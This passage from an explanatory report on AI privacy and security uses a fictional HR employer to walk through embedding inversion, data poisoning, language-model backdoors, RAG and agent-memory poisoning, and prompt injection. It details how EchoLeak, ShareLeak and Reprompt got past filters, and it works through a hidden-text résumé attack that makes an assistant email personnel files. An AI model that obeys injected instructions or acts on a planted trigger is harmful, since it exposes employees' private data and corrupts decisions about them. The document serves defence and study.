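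The researchers gave each model the 50 tokens (words or parts of words) before a name and recorded what it wrote next. The smallest Llama model wrote the correct name once, the same as before fine-tuning. When they also supplied the name's first letter, fine-tuning raised the count from 25 to 91, but the correct answers included only 15 different names both before and after. They also counted names from the data set that appeared in the wrong place. For a Llama model three times the size, fine-tuning raised this count from 945 to 4,803. Many of these matches must be coincidences, since the original model produced 945 of them without having processed the records. In models with 8 to 12 billion weights, fine-tuning had no consistent effect.

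Details that appear only in inputs can therefore leak, but they were recovered exactly far less often than the Enron phone numbers. Repetition also mattered less, with a name's frequency explaining under 24% of the variation in how often it leaked. This may be because Al Sahili and colleagues repeated whole emails, while a patient's name recurs within different text. Szep and colleagues suspect that frequency matters less than the surrounding text and how useful a detail is for the task.

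They also tried differential privacy with ε between 2 and 8. On the discharge summaries, it cut the number of names by more than 60%, even though these values give a weak privacy guarantee. But training became unstable and results varied a lot between runs, so a company that uses such settings has to measure the leakage in its own model.

### Fine-tuning that revives older memories

Tarn fine-tunes its ranker every quarter, and a model gradually stops repeating text from earlier rounds. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sleeping Secrets* that an attacker can make a model repeat some of that text again. They trained six models on pairs of names and email addresses from Enron, then trained them on Wikipedia text until they recalled fewer of the addresses.

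In their experiment, the attacker has only the final model and no real addresses. The attacker prompts the model for many people's addresses, keeps the answers the model assigns the highest probability, right or wrong, and fine-tunes it on them. This increased the share of target addresses recalled by 6 to 21 percentage points. In a matched comparison, recall rose from 42% to 63% in a model that had once trained on the targets but did not rise in one that had never processed them. The extra fine-tuning therefore did more than teach the model the usual format of Enron addresses.

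The effect was much weaker for random pairings and after a procedure designed to make the model forget particular data. It also requires the ability to fine-tune the model, which someone who has stolen the weights would have but an employee typing into a chat window would not. If someone steals Tarn's weights, a test in which the current ranker repeats nothing from last year's applications would not prove that those applications are safe.

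### How fine-tuning removes access rules

Leaks can also happen without an attacker. Tarn's HR assistant fetches documents when someone asks a question, so ordinary software can first check whether that person may read them. If Tarn fine-tuned the assistant's model on policies, pay files and grievances together, software couldn't make that check, because the model would use the same weights to answer a warehouse picker and the head of HR. Bhatt and colleagues write that this "flattens internal data silos", giving the example of an employee outside HR who learns about pay rules from a model trained on HR files. The model may only paraphrase a file, so searching its answers for copied sentences would miss the leak. A filter could detect a salary in an answer, but not which file it came from or whether this user may see it.

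Their strict rule lets a person use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training data, so adding restricted documents can reduce the number of people who may use the model. Suppose Tarn has 200 policies open to all 5,000 employees, 300 pay documents open to 30 people in HR, and 100 grievance files open to four of those 30. It could train one model for everyone on the 200 policies, one for HR on the 500 policies and pay documents, and one for the four caseworkers on all 600 documents.

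Bhatt and colleagues reject noise, filters and data cleaning as substitutes because these only make leaks less likely. They have a commercial interest, since Microsoft sells a fine-tuning product that uses their method. Many companies may accept a small risk for harmless documents, but the argument is stronger for grievance and sick leave records, where one leaked answer can do lasting harm. The rule also helps after a leak, because the list of training documents shows what any user could have learned.

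### Turning embeddings back into text

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed how to recover text from its embedding. Some companies send only embeddings, which look like meaningless lists of numbers, to an outside search service to keep the text private. The attack uses a model trained on millions of texts and their embeddings to make a first guess at the text. It then computes the embedding of the guess and compares it with the stolen one, and a second model uses the difference to rewrite the guess. The attack repeats these steps for up to 50 rounds.

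Suppose the stolen embedding is (0.85, 0.15), with two numbers as in the earlier example. The guess "employee has a sore arm" gives (0.70, 0.30), and the rewrite "employee has a back injury" gives (0.84, 0.16), which is much closer. Many sentences have nearly the same two-number embedding, but very few have nearly the same embedding when it contains 768 or 1,536 numbers, so a close match at that length usually means that the wording is close too.

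The attack exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts (roughly 25 words) from one open embedding model and 61% from a commercial OpenAI model. For texts of about 81 tokens, the OpenAI figure fell to 8%. Inexact recovery can still expose personal details. In short extracts from clinical notes, the attack recovered 26% of the extracts word for word but 89% of the patients' full names. Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main experiments with similar results, confirmed that longer texts are harder to recover, and recovered some passwords.

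Newer commercial models remain vulnerable. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five rounds of correction. They recovered 47% of health-related prompts and 25% of general ones exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and 32% and 19% from Mistral's model. The health prompts weren't medical records, and they often had standard openings such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to recover. But they resemble the short questions that employees send to an HR assistant, so Tarn's tickets may be easier to recover than long passages from its personnel files.

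Training the original attack took two days on four graphics processors, and embedding the five million training texts cost about $35 at 2023 prices. Later attacks need less preparation. *ALGEN* (2025) works with a handful of leaked samples. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack that needs no training for the particular embedding model, only the ability to send it queries. It takes about 30 seconds per email on one graphics processor, so twelve passages from Pereira's file would take six minutes. The attack revealed information from more than 80% of Enron emails, though this measure is generous because a language model counted a reconstruction that gave away any information at all. One reconstruction was garbled but still showed that the recipient had been promoted to managing director.

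*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares several methods and concludes that all require either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, needed neither. They translated embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one by matching the overall shape of the two collections, then applied the inversion method of Zhang and colleagues. For some pairs of models, this revealed information about up to 80% of 50 Enron emails. But the translation needs many stolen embeddings. In one test, it matched 81% of texts correctly after training on 50,000 but only 1% after training on 10,000. Keeping the name of the embedding model secret may therefore protect a small index but not a large one.

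Adding noise to the embeddings is an unreliable defence. Morris and colleagues found a noise level that made search only 2% worse and reduced their reconstruction score to 13% of its former value, but the later attack by Zhang and colleagues still worked at that noise level. Seputis and Langerak had some success storing each number less precisely, but they tested this only against the original attack.

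Zhang and colleagues conclude that a company should treat stolen embeddings as stolen documents. This makes no difference for Tarn's own index, which stores each passage beside its embedding, so a thief can read the text directly. It matters for copies that hold only embeddings, such as those in a cache or an outside search service. Responders have an advantage here that they lack when model weights are stolen, because each embedding belongs to a known passage. Tarn can list the people mentioned in the stolen passages if it has kept a record of which embedding belongs to which passage.

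The table compares these leaks with model inversion.

| Leak | What it needs | What it yields | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | Scores, explanations or weights, and usually most of the person's other details | A likely value for a hidden field, or a typical record for a label | Anyone who fits the pattern, in the training data or not |
| Membership inference | The person's record, the model's scores and similar data for shadow models | The likelihood that the record was in the training data | People in the training data |
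| Training-data extraction | A generative model and usually the text before the secret | Names, numbers or passages, sometimes word for word | People mentioned in the training text |
| Reviving older memories | The ability to fine-tune the model | Details that the model had stopped repeating | People in earlier training data |
| Use of a model fine-tuned on mixed files | An ordinary user account | Facts from files that the user may not open | People mentioned in those files |
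| Embedding inversion | Stolen embeddings and usually access to the embedding model | Short texts almost word for word, or names and the gist of longer ones | People mentioned in the indexed passages |

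## Data poisoning: changing what a system learns or looks up

Data poisoning puts false information into the data that a system learns from or retrieves, whereas model inversion and the other leaks take information out. Some definitions are narrower. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes poisoning as tampering with training samples, which lowers a model's overall accuracy. CoSAI also limits the term to training data, but assumes the attacker wants a specific behaviour. The wider definition suits Tarn better, because its HR assistant never trains on company documents but can still repeat false information from them.

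| What the attacker corrupts | Example at Tarn | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Invented applications among the ranker's training data | The ranker wrongly favours or rejects people who resemble the invented applicants |
| Labels | "Interview" decisions changed to "reject" | Qualified applicants lose interviews |
| A downloaded model | A base model with hidden behaviour | An applicant's score depends on a phrase that only the attacker knows |
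| Retrieved documents | A false sick-leave policy in the index | Employees give up pay or leave that they are owed |
| Agent memory | A note that one employee's records are now under a colleague's number | The employee gets false answers, and the colleague's details leak |

Some attackers want to make a model worse for everyone, which is fairly easy to notice. Others want to change one decision, or the decisions about one group. Attackers can also plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a certain phrase in a résumé. Targeted attacks and backdoors can go unnoticed for a long time because the system works normally for almost everybody.

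### How twenty false labels change a ranker

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Tarn's ranker were as simple as its resignation-risk model and turned z into the probability that a recruiter would offer an interview. The ranker recommends everyone who scores 50% or more. Of the 40,000 past applications, 50 came from graduates of Velm College, and recruiters interviewed 30 of them. The 50 résumés are otherwise alike, and everything in them except the college adds up to z = 0.2, which would give a probability of 55%.

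1. During training, a Velm graduate marked "interview" pushes the weight for Velm College up slightly, and one marked "reject" pushes it down.
2. The weight settles where these pushes cancel out. In this type of model, that happens when the average prediction for Velm graduates equals the share of them marked "interview". The share is 30 out of 50, or 60%, so the weight settles at about +0.2.
3. Someone with access to the recruitment database changes 20 of the 30 interviews to rejections.
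4. At the next quarterly training, only 10 of the 50 are marked "interview". The weight falls to about −1.6, where the average prediction is 20%.

After the attacker changed 0.05% of the labels, a new applicant from Velm with the same résumé scores 20% and gets no interview. That résumé still scores 55% if the applicant went to a college that the ranker has no weight for.

The attack barely changes average accuracy. Suppose Tarn tests the ranker on 4,000 other applications with correct labels, including five from Velm graduates, three of whom got interviews. The original ranker recommends all five and is right about three. The poisoned one rejects all five and is right about two. That is one more error in 4,000 applications, so accuracy falls by 0.025 percentage points. If the attacker also altered the test labels at the same rate, only one of the five would be marked "interview". The poisoned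 ranker would then be right about four, and its measured accuracy would be higher than before the attack.

An experiment with a real language model had a similar result. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights to screen résumés and added training examples that taught it to refuse requests about Stanford University graduates. With 1% of the data poisoned, the system rejected 27% of the Stanford graduates' résumés, whatever the job. It rejected only 2% of the same résumés when they named a different university.

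### Backdoors in models that others trained

Much of the training text for general language models, like the one behind Tarn's ranker, comes from public websites where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Planting 250 documents was enough to poison models of every size, although the largest trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

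The backdoor made the model write gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared and write normally otherwise. Such a backdoor could make Tarn's assistant useless for certain questions, but it would not reveal anyone's data or favour an applicant.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. Tarn therefore can't count on tens of thousands of genuine applications to dilute a few false ones. Adding applications from other colleges would not change the simple ranker's average prediction for Velm graduates either.

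The study leaves open whether such a backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and whether 250 documents would be enough for more complicated behaviour. It also did not test models with more than 13 billion weights. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the first two questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted roughly 500,000 documents, 0.1% of the training text, that taught models to run an attacker's command whenever a file path contained a certain company's name. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents.

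The backdoor survived, and the largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced the command for 92.7% of prompts that contained the trigger. The smallest, with 600 million, did so for 13.1%. These figures overstate how often a single attempt works, because a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. An average success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% figure. A different trigger, a rare string of characters in the material that the agent reads, worked for only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. When the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string worked for 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The figure of 250 documents is therefore not a general threshold, and a backdoor that makes an agent act may need far more.

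Tarn's own fine-tuning would not reliably remove a backdoor from a downloaded model. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on clean data cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a model with 7 billion weights, and to 49% in one with 3 billion. A backdoor designed to persist still worked 80% of the time in the larger model and 74% in the smaller one.

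### False documents in the HR assistant's index

An attacker can poison the HR assistant just by getting a document into its index. The attack works if the assistant fetches the document when someone asks the relevant question and the text leads the model to the false answer. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the question about staying off with a bad back was (0.9, 0.1), and the real sick-leave policy scored 0.74. A false page written to resemble the question might have the same embedding as the question. It would then score 0.82, so the assistant would fetch it ahead of the policy.

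In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five texts per question in a database of 2.7 million. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions in one standard set. The attacker could add texts but could not read the database or send questions to the model. Zou and colleagues mention that an insider could poison a company's private database, and at Tarn anyone who can edit the HR wiki could do this.

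The false text doesn't have to contain instructions to the model, as prompt injection usually does. The texts in *ToxicRAG* (2026) look like updates to existing knowledge. At Tarn, such a text might state that sick pay now ends after ten days, and an employee who believes the assistant's answer might go back to work injured.

Later tests show that the success rate depends heavily on the conditions. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, repeated the attack on 100 questions with a system that fetches five passages at a time. The false claim appeared in 96 answers when they planted five texts, which can crowd out every genuine passage, and in 60 when they planted one. TrustRAG, a defence that filters passages and resolves conflicts between them, reduced the count to 32 with five planted texts but left it at 60 with one.

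However, counting answers that contain the false claim can be misleading. With one planted text, TrustRAG appeared to prevent 20 failures and cause 20 new ones. The researchers read the 20 new failures and found that 14 mentioned the false claim only to question or reject it. They then had a language model judge which answers endorsed the claim. By this measure, TrustRAG reduced failures from 35 to 11. Simply telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence increased them from 35 to 61. An employer should therefore test such a warning before relying on it.

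Many early attacks also depended on favourable conditions. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that these attacks became much weaker when the system split documents into passages at unexpected places, and that slightly rewording a question could halve their success. The researchers then trained a language model to write poisoned text that withstands both changes. Under realistic conditions, it was up to 1.68 times as effective at planting false facts as earlier attacks. Tarn could overestimate its assistant's safety if it tested only with the older attacks.

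Success rates also depend on the model. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports results for 15 attack scenarios on five models, with success rates from 47% for GPT-5.3 to 93% for Llama 4. In the same study, the system fetched the planted documents together in 38% of cases, but in none when its search combined embeddings with ordinary word matching. That defence may be less effective against the attack by Hu, Jiang and colleagues, who trained their model to write texts that score well on both kinds of search.

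### False entries in an agent's memory

An agent's memory is also a searchable store of text, but the agent writes many of the entries itself. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can write to the memory directly and whose trigger phrase appears in a user's request. When the trigger was present, the agents fetched a planted entry 82% of the time, and the attack succeeded from start to finish 63% of the time. On requests without the trigger, performance dropped by less than 1%.

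*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that works through ordinary conversation if all users share one memory. The attacker asks questions about a patient and adds a false claim that the patient's data is now under another patient's number. The agent saves its answers as examples, and the attacker gradually shortens the claim until the saved questions look routine. Across several agents, 98.2% of the attempts produced a false entry in memory, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim led to the attacker's result.

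At Tarn, an attack like this could give Pereira a colleague's leave balance when she asks for her own. She would plan around the wrong number, and someone with no right to the colleague's data would see it. Keeping a separate memory for each employee would block the attack unless the attacker took over Pereira's account.

Genuine entries compete with the false ones, which can weaken the attack considerably. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), MINJA's success rate fell from 62% to under 7% when the memory already held six correct entries, two of them about the victim. The test covered only one victim and one question, and success rose to 38% when the agent fetched ten entries at a time instead of three. In tests by Dong and colleagues, increasing the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success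 from 69% to 31% on one hospital data set, but it stayed above 80% on another data set and in a shopping test. New employees may be at more risk than Pereira because the memory holds few correct entries about them.

An outsider can also poison an agent's memory without using the agent. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, added a malicious instruction to one item that an agent read during a task, such as an email, then let the agent continue with ordinary work. They tested five memory systems with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Depending on the system, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs. When they tailored the text to each system, the range was 30% to 71%. In a separate test with more varied tasks and a memory already filled with about 50 ordinary conversations, the range was 0% to 45%.

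An agent that acts on a false entry may also save a record of what it did, which creates another false entry. With the tailored texts, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that fetched poisoned entries fetched at least one that an agent had created this way. If Tarn deleted only the original entry, the ones created from it would stay in the memory.

### Poisoning, bias, drift and honest mistakes

An event counts as poisoning only if someone plants or alters data in order to change what the system outputs. CoSAI lists poisoning, bias and drift as separate types of incident, but they can be hard to tell apart.

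Suppose Tarn's recruiters have for years rejected applicants over 50 more often than equally qualified younger ones, and the ranker learns to do the same. This is bias, because the labels accurately record unfair decisions that nobody made to influence the ranker. It is poisoning if a recruiter knows that the ranker learns from these decisions and rejects older applicants to teach it to do the same. Both cases could leave the same records in the database, so no test of the data or the model could tell them apart. Tarn would need other evidence, such as the recruiter's messages.

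A manager who inflates review scores to get bonuses for the team may be committing fraud. The false scores may later distort the resignation-risk model, but this is not poisoning because the manager did not intend that effect. If the manager instead inflates the scores to make the team look unlikely to resign, at first this changes only the model's inputs for those employees, not its formula. It becomes poisoning when the false scores enter the next training set, where they can change the formula for everyone.

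Drift happens when conditions change after a model is trained. If Tarn abolishes night shifts, people with back injuries may stop resigning, and a model trained on last year's data will overestimate their risk of resigning even though nobody has falsified anything. An attacker could imitate drift by spreading false labels over several quarters, but the labels would conflict with other records, such as interview calendars.

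Finally, an HR officer might upload last year's leave policy by mistake. The assistant then gives the same wrong answers as it would after an attack, and employees lose the same days of leave. Tarn still has to remove the document and find out who relied on it, even though this is not poisoning. Investigators often establish intent last, and the wrong answers continue while the team waits for proof of an attack, so it makes sense to open such a case as a suspected loss of integrity and settle the cause later.

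### Finding the poison

Provenance records show who added or changed each piece of data, when, and from which account. In the Velm example, they would show one account changing 20 decisions, and the calendars would show interviews with 20 people whom the database lists as rejected. Tarn can use these records only if it was already keeping them before the attack. It usually has none for a downloaded model, because the developer chose the training text. Even the developer may find nothing suspicious, since the most effective poison in experiments by Hu, Hu and colleagues looked like ordinary technical documents.

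Influence estimates measure how much a prediction would change if a given record were missing from the training data. Retraining the model once for each record would give the exact answer but takes too long for large models, so engineers use approximations. Removing one of the 40 Velm rejections would raise the average prediction for Velm graduates only from 20% (10 in 50) to 20.4% (10 in 49). One record has so little effect that the team has to look at groups. The estimates can narrow the search from 40,000 records to 50, but the 20 false rejections have the same influence as the 20 genuine ones, so the team needs provenance records to tell them apart. It should then correct the false records rather than delete them, because deleting them would raise the average prediction to 33%, while correcting them would restore it to 60%.

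The team can also train a second model on data it trusts, such as a copy from before the suspicious account existed, and compare the two models' scores. The comparison has to cover individual applicants or small groups, because the two versions of the simple ranker differ on only one application in 800. Because fine-tuned language models vary somewhat from one training run to the next, a group whose scores nearly all move in the same direction is more suspicious than scattered differences.

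Held-out tests use examples the model did not train on, with labels the attacker could not change. They work better with pairs of résumés that differ in only one detail. At the rates in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, 20 Stanford résumés would produce about five rejections, and the same 20 with another university would produce fewer than one. A computer can easily do the 10,000 runs needed to try 500 universities on 20 résumés, but the team will only find effects in the details it thought to vary.

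A backdoor with an unknown trigger can pass all of these tests. The poisoned models of Hu, Hu and colleagues did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. Without the trigger, they produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. The researchers recommend checking each action before the agent takes it, which can stop a harmful command whatever the trigger.

Some detectors look for unusual patterns in the similarity scores of retrieved documents. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, these detectors caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage, but none that used five. With five, there may be no genuine passages left for the planted ones to stand out from. If Tarn has saved the passages behind a suspicious answer, it can remove one and ask the model again without fetching a replacement. If the false answer disappears, it depended on that passage.

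This check can also expose false passages that seem harmless. Dahal and Xiong tested planted texts that produce a false answer only when combined with a genuine document. For example, Tarn's real policy might require a certificate from an approved clinic for sick pay, while a planted page gives a false list of approved clinics. A reviewer who reads either page alone may see nothing wrong.

Detectors for poisoned memory have had mixed results. Dong and colleagues asked a language model to flag malicious queries. With a prompt written for the hospital attack, the model caught 131 of 135 malicious queries on one hospital data set but none of 135 in the shopping test. With a general prompt, it caught 53 of the shopping attacks but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on the hospital data. A newer defence, *MIND* (2026), reduced two measures of attack success from 47% to 20% and from 73% to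 34%.

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues used a language model to help score how trustworthy each new entry was before the agent saved it. With one model, the defence rejected all 23 entries, which left the memory empty. With another, it accepted 82 entries, each with a perfect score, but 54 of them were poisoned. The researchers suggest checking the claims in new entries against a reliable database. At Tarn, if someone tells the assistant that Pereira's records are now under another employee number, ordinary software can look up her number in the HR database before the assistant saves the claim.

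## Prompt injection: text that the system obeys

A false sick-leave policy in Tarn's index can make the HR assistant give a wrong answer. With prompt injection, an attacker can also make the assistant take actions, such as opening a personnel file and emailing the contents.

### Why a model cannot separate instructions from data

SQL injection is an older, similar problem in databases. Suppose a search box in Tarn's HR software pastes whatever the user types into a command in SQL, the language that most databases use. Someone who types a name followed by another command can get the database to run that command too. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately. The database treats everything the user typed as a name, so it searches for an employee with that name and doesn't run the added command.

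A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. Tarn's software joins its own instructions, the recruiter's question and the fetched passages into one text, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. Tarn can label a passage as a document, but the labels are only more tokens, which make the model less likely to follow instructions in the passage but don't rule it out. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

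### Direct injection, indirect injection and related attacks

In direct prompt injection, the user types the text. A warehouse picker might tell Tarn's assistant to ignore its rules and show a colleague's salary. The picker gains little from this if the software checks permissions before it fetches a document.

In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in something the model reads, such as a résumé, an email or a shared file. The user may be an innocent recruiter. The permission check doesn't help, since the assistant uses the recruiter's access and the recruiter is allowed to read the files.

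Jailbreaking is an attempt to make a model break the safety rules its developer trained into it, for example by explaining how to build a weapon. Prompt injection can use requests for tasks the assistant normally does, such as opening files and sending emails, but the requests come from an attacker rather than the user. A model that resists jailbreaks may therefore still follow an injected instruction.

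Data poisoning changes the information a system relies on, whereas prompt injection gives the system instructions. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) also distinguish them by timing. Classical poisoning acts during training, while instructions planted in an agent's external data act when the agent runs.

A single file can contain both data poisoning and prompt injection. Suppose someone plants a wiki page that falsely says sick pay ends after ten days and also tells the assistant to email an outside address the sick-leave record of anyone who asks. The false rule is poisoning, and the instruction to send records is prompt injection. Deleting the page stops both, but Tarn then has to look for employees who relied on the wrong answer and for emails the assistant sent. A team that records the page only as poisoning might never check the emails.

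### From a résumé to an outgoing email

Suppose Tarn's assistant can search résumés and personnel files and send email. Someone who wants to know what Tarn pays its shift planners applies for a job there.

1. The applicant uploads a résumé with a paragraph in tiny white letters. Tarn's software extracts all the text, whatever its colour, and adds it to the index.
2. A recruiter asks the assistant which applicants have planned night shifts. The assistant fetches the passage that contains the hidden paragraph.
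3. The paragraph imitates a note from HR and asks for the files of current shift planners. The assistant fetches Joan Pereira's file, with her salary and her back injury, because the recruiter has access to it.
4. The paragraph also asks for a summary to go to an address in the résumé, and the assistant emails it there.

The theft happens only if every step works, so its probability is a product:

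P(theft) = P(fetched) × P(followed) × P(files within reach) × P(sent)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps worked. If the assistant fetches the passage in 40% of relevant conversations and follows it in 5% of those, and nothing blocks the last two steps, the theft succeeds in 0.4 × 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 2% of relevant conversations. A filter that halves the 5% reduces the total to 1%. If any of the four probabilities is zero, the theft can't happen this way.

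| Link | How Tarn could remove it | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant fetches the text | Keep résumés out of the index that the HR assistant searches | The hidden paragraph never reaches the assistant |
| The model follows it | No known method does this completely | The risk falls but remains |
| Private data is within reach | Allow access to one résumé and no personnel files while the assistant handles an application | The applicant can get back only the details in that résumé |
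| Data can leave | Block outside email, and links and images from outside addresses | Pereira's details may appear on the recruiter's screen but stay inside Tarn |

Stopping the assistant from sending data out prevents theft, but the same injected paragraph could still make it cancel a rival candidate's interview or save a false note in its memory.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's emails, files and chats, had all of these links in early 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim could extract private data by sending a user one email. The flaw is CVE-2025-32711 in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

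Microsoft had several safeguards, and the researchers found a way around each. A filter checked incoming text for injected instructions, so they worded the email as advice to its human reader and never mentioned AI. To make Copilot fetch the email, they repeated the instructions under many headings, including onboarding, HR questions and leave of absence. Copilot's search could match each part of a long email separately, so each heading gave the email another chance to match a user's question.

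The instructions were to put the most sensitive information Copilot could find into a web address. Copilot removed ordinary links to outside sites but missed links in a less common format. The researchers then used an image instead of a link, because a browser loads images without a click. The browser accepted images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would pass the request on to any other site. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, calls this version zero-click, although the user still had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email.

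The email also contained an instruction for Copilot never to refer to it, so the sources listed under an answer are poor evidence of what the model read.

The researchers demonstrated the attack, and Microsoft reported no real victims. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* cites Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Microsoft needed five months to fix it, and discovered further problems after a first attempt in April. Ravia thinks that no setting available to a customer's administrators would have prevented the attack. (Aim sold protection against attacks of this kind.)

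In a blog post, Willison (2025) uses "lethal trifecta" to mean the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An HR assistant that reads applications and writes emails can easily have all three.

### ShareLeak

Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own agents. ShareLeak (CVE-2026-21520), a prompt injection vulnerability in Copilot Studio, worked through a public web form, much like the forms employers use for job applications. *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reports on tests in which researchers at Capsule Security filled a comment field with text that imitated a system message. The agent then looked up customer data in connected lists and emailed it to the researchers.

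Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the data still left. Data-loss prevention software, which should stop confidential data leaving a company, did not trigger because the agent sent the email with a function it had permission to use. A flagged action can still go ahead, so responders have to check whether it did.

Capsule found the flaw in November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that listed no exploitation as of 24 January. Capsule didn't publish the attack until April, so earlier misuse could have been discovered since that assessment. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) also lists the flaw as not exploited.

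However, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, classes the case as an incident with realised harm and describes the flaws as exploited in practice. Capsule's data theft was a test, so counting every entry in such a monitor as an attack on real victims gives too high a number.

Capsule extracted data from Salesforce's Agentforce in a similar way, through a public form for sales enquiries. Salesforce had stopped an earlier attack by restricting which web addresses the agent could use, but the new attack sent the data by email, which the restriction did not cover.

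### Reprompt and its disputed CVE number

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The victim clicks a genuine Microsoft link that contains a prompt, and Copilot runs the prompt as if the victim had typed it. The attack resembles both direct and indirect injection, because the prompt arrives as the user's own request but an attacker wrote it.

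Copilot removed private details from its first request to an outside website but not when it repeated the request, so the researchers told it to do everything twice. Their server answered each request with new instructions based on what Copilot had already revealed, even after the victim closed the chat. The original link doesn't show what an attacker took, so an investigator also needs records of the later requests.

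Reprompt was also a demonstration, by researchers at the security company Varonis, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). Pustozerova and colleagues list the attack as CVE-2026-24307, but this seems to be a mistake. Varonis gives no CVE number and says that Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot customers, but Microsoft's record for that number, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), concerns that product. Microsoft also reserved the number on 21 January, a week after Ars Technica reported Microsoft's fix for Reprompt. CISA listed no exploitation under that number either, but this may not be evidence about Reprompt.

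Varonis later attacked the business version too. Its account of the SearchLeak attack (CVE-2026-42824), republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, describes how one click on a link could expose a victim's emails, calendar and files. Computing's *SearchLeak attack turns Copilot Enterprise into an insider threat* reports that every step in the attack was necessary, as in the Tarn example. Microsoft has fixed this flaw as well.

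Pustozerova and colleagues find a large research literature on attacks against AI but relatively few documented incidents in operation. They cite studies in which attackers mostly preferred cheaper and more reliable methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. That is a reason for Tarn to keep its payroll playbook, but it is weak evidence that injection is rare, because a company without records of what its agent read would have trouble recognising a case.

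### Hidden text in résumés

An applicant may also use injection to get an interview. David C gives the example of a résumé with hidden text that tells the model to approve it. If this works, no data leaves Tarn, but the applicant takes someone else's place on the shortlist.

A general language model prompted to "score this résumé" is an obvious target for prompt injection. Fine-tuning may have made Tarn's ranker less responsive to instructions, but Tarn shouldn't assume it ignores them. The resignation-risk model accepts only numbers, so nobody can inject text into it.

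A ranker that never follows hidden instructions might still reward an applicant who hides a list of false skills in a résumé. To separate this effect from prompt injection, Tarn could make two copies of each of 200 past résumés, one with a hidden instruction and one with harmless hidden text of the same length.

Suppose the ranker recommends 20 of the harmless copies and 32 of the copies with instructions, with 14 applicants gaining a recommendation and two losing one. If the instruction had no effect, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time. Tarn would then know that the ranker follows this instruction, but not how it responds to other instructions.

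Tarn can find hidden text by turning each page into an image, running text recognition on it and comparing the result with the extracted text. This misses instructions in ordinary visible print. It also flags innocent differences, such as image descriptions for blind readers, so a recruiter should look at the résumé before anyone accuses the applicant.

### Filters and attackers who adapt

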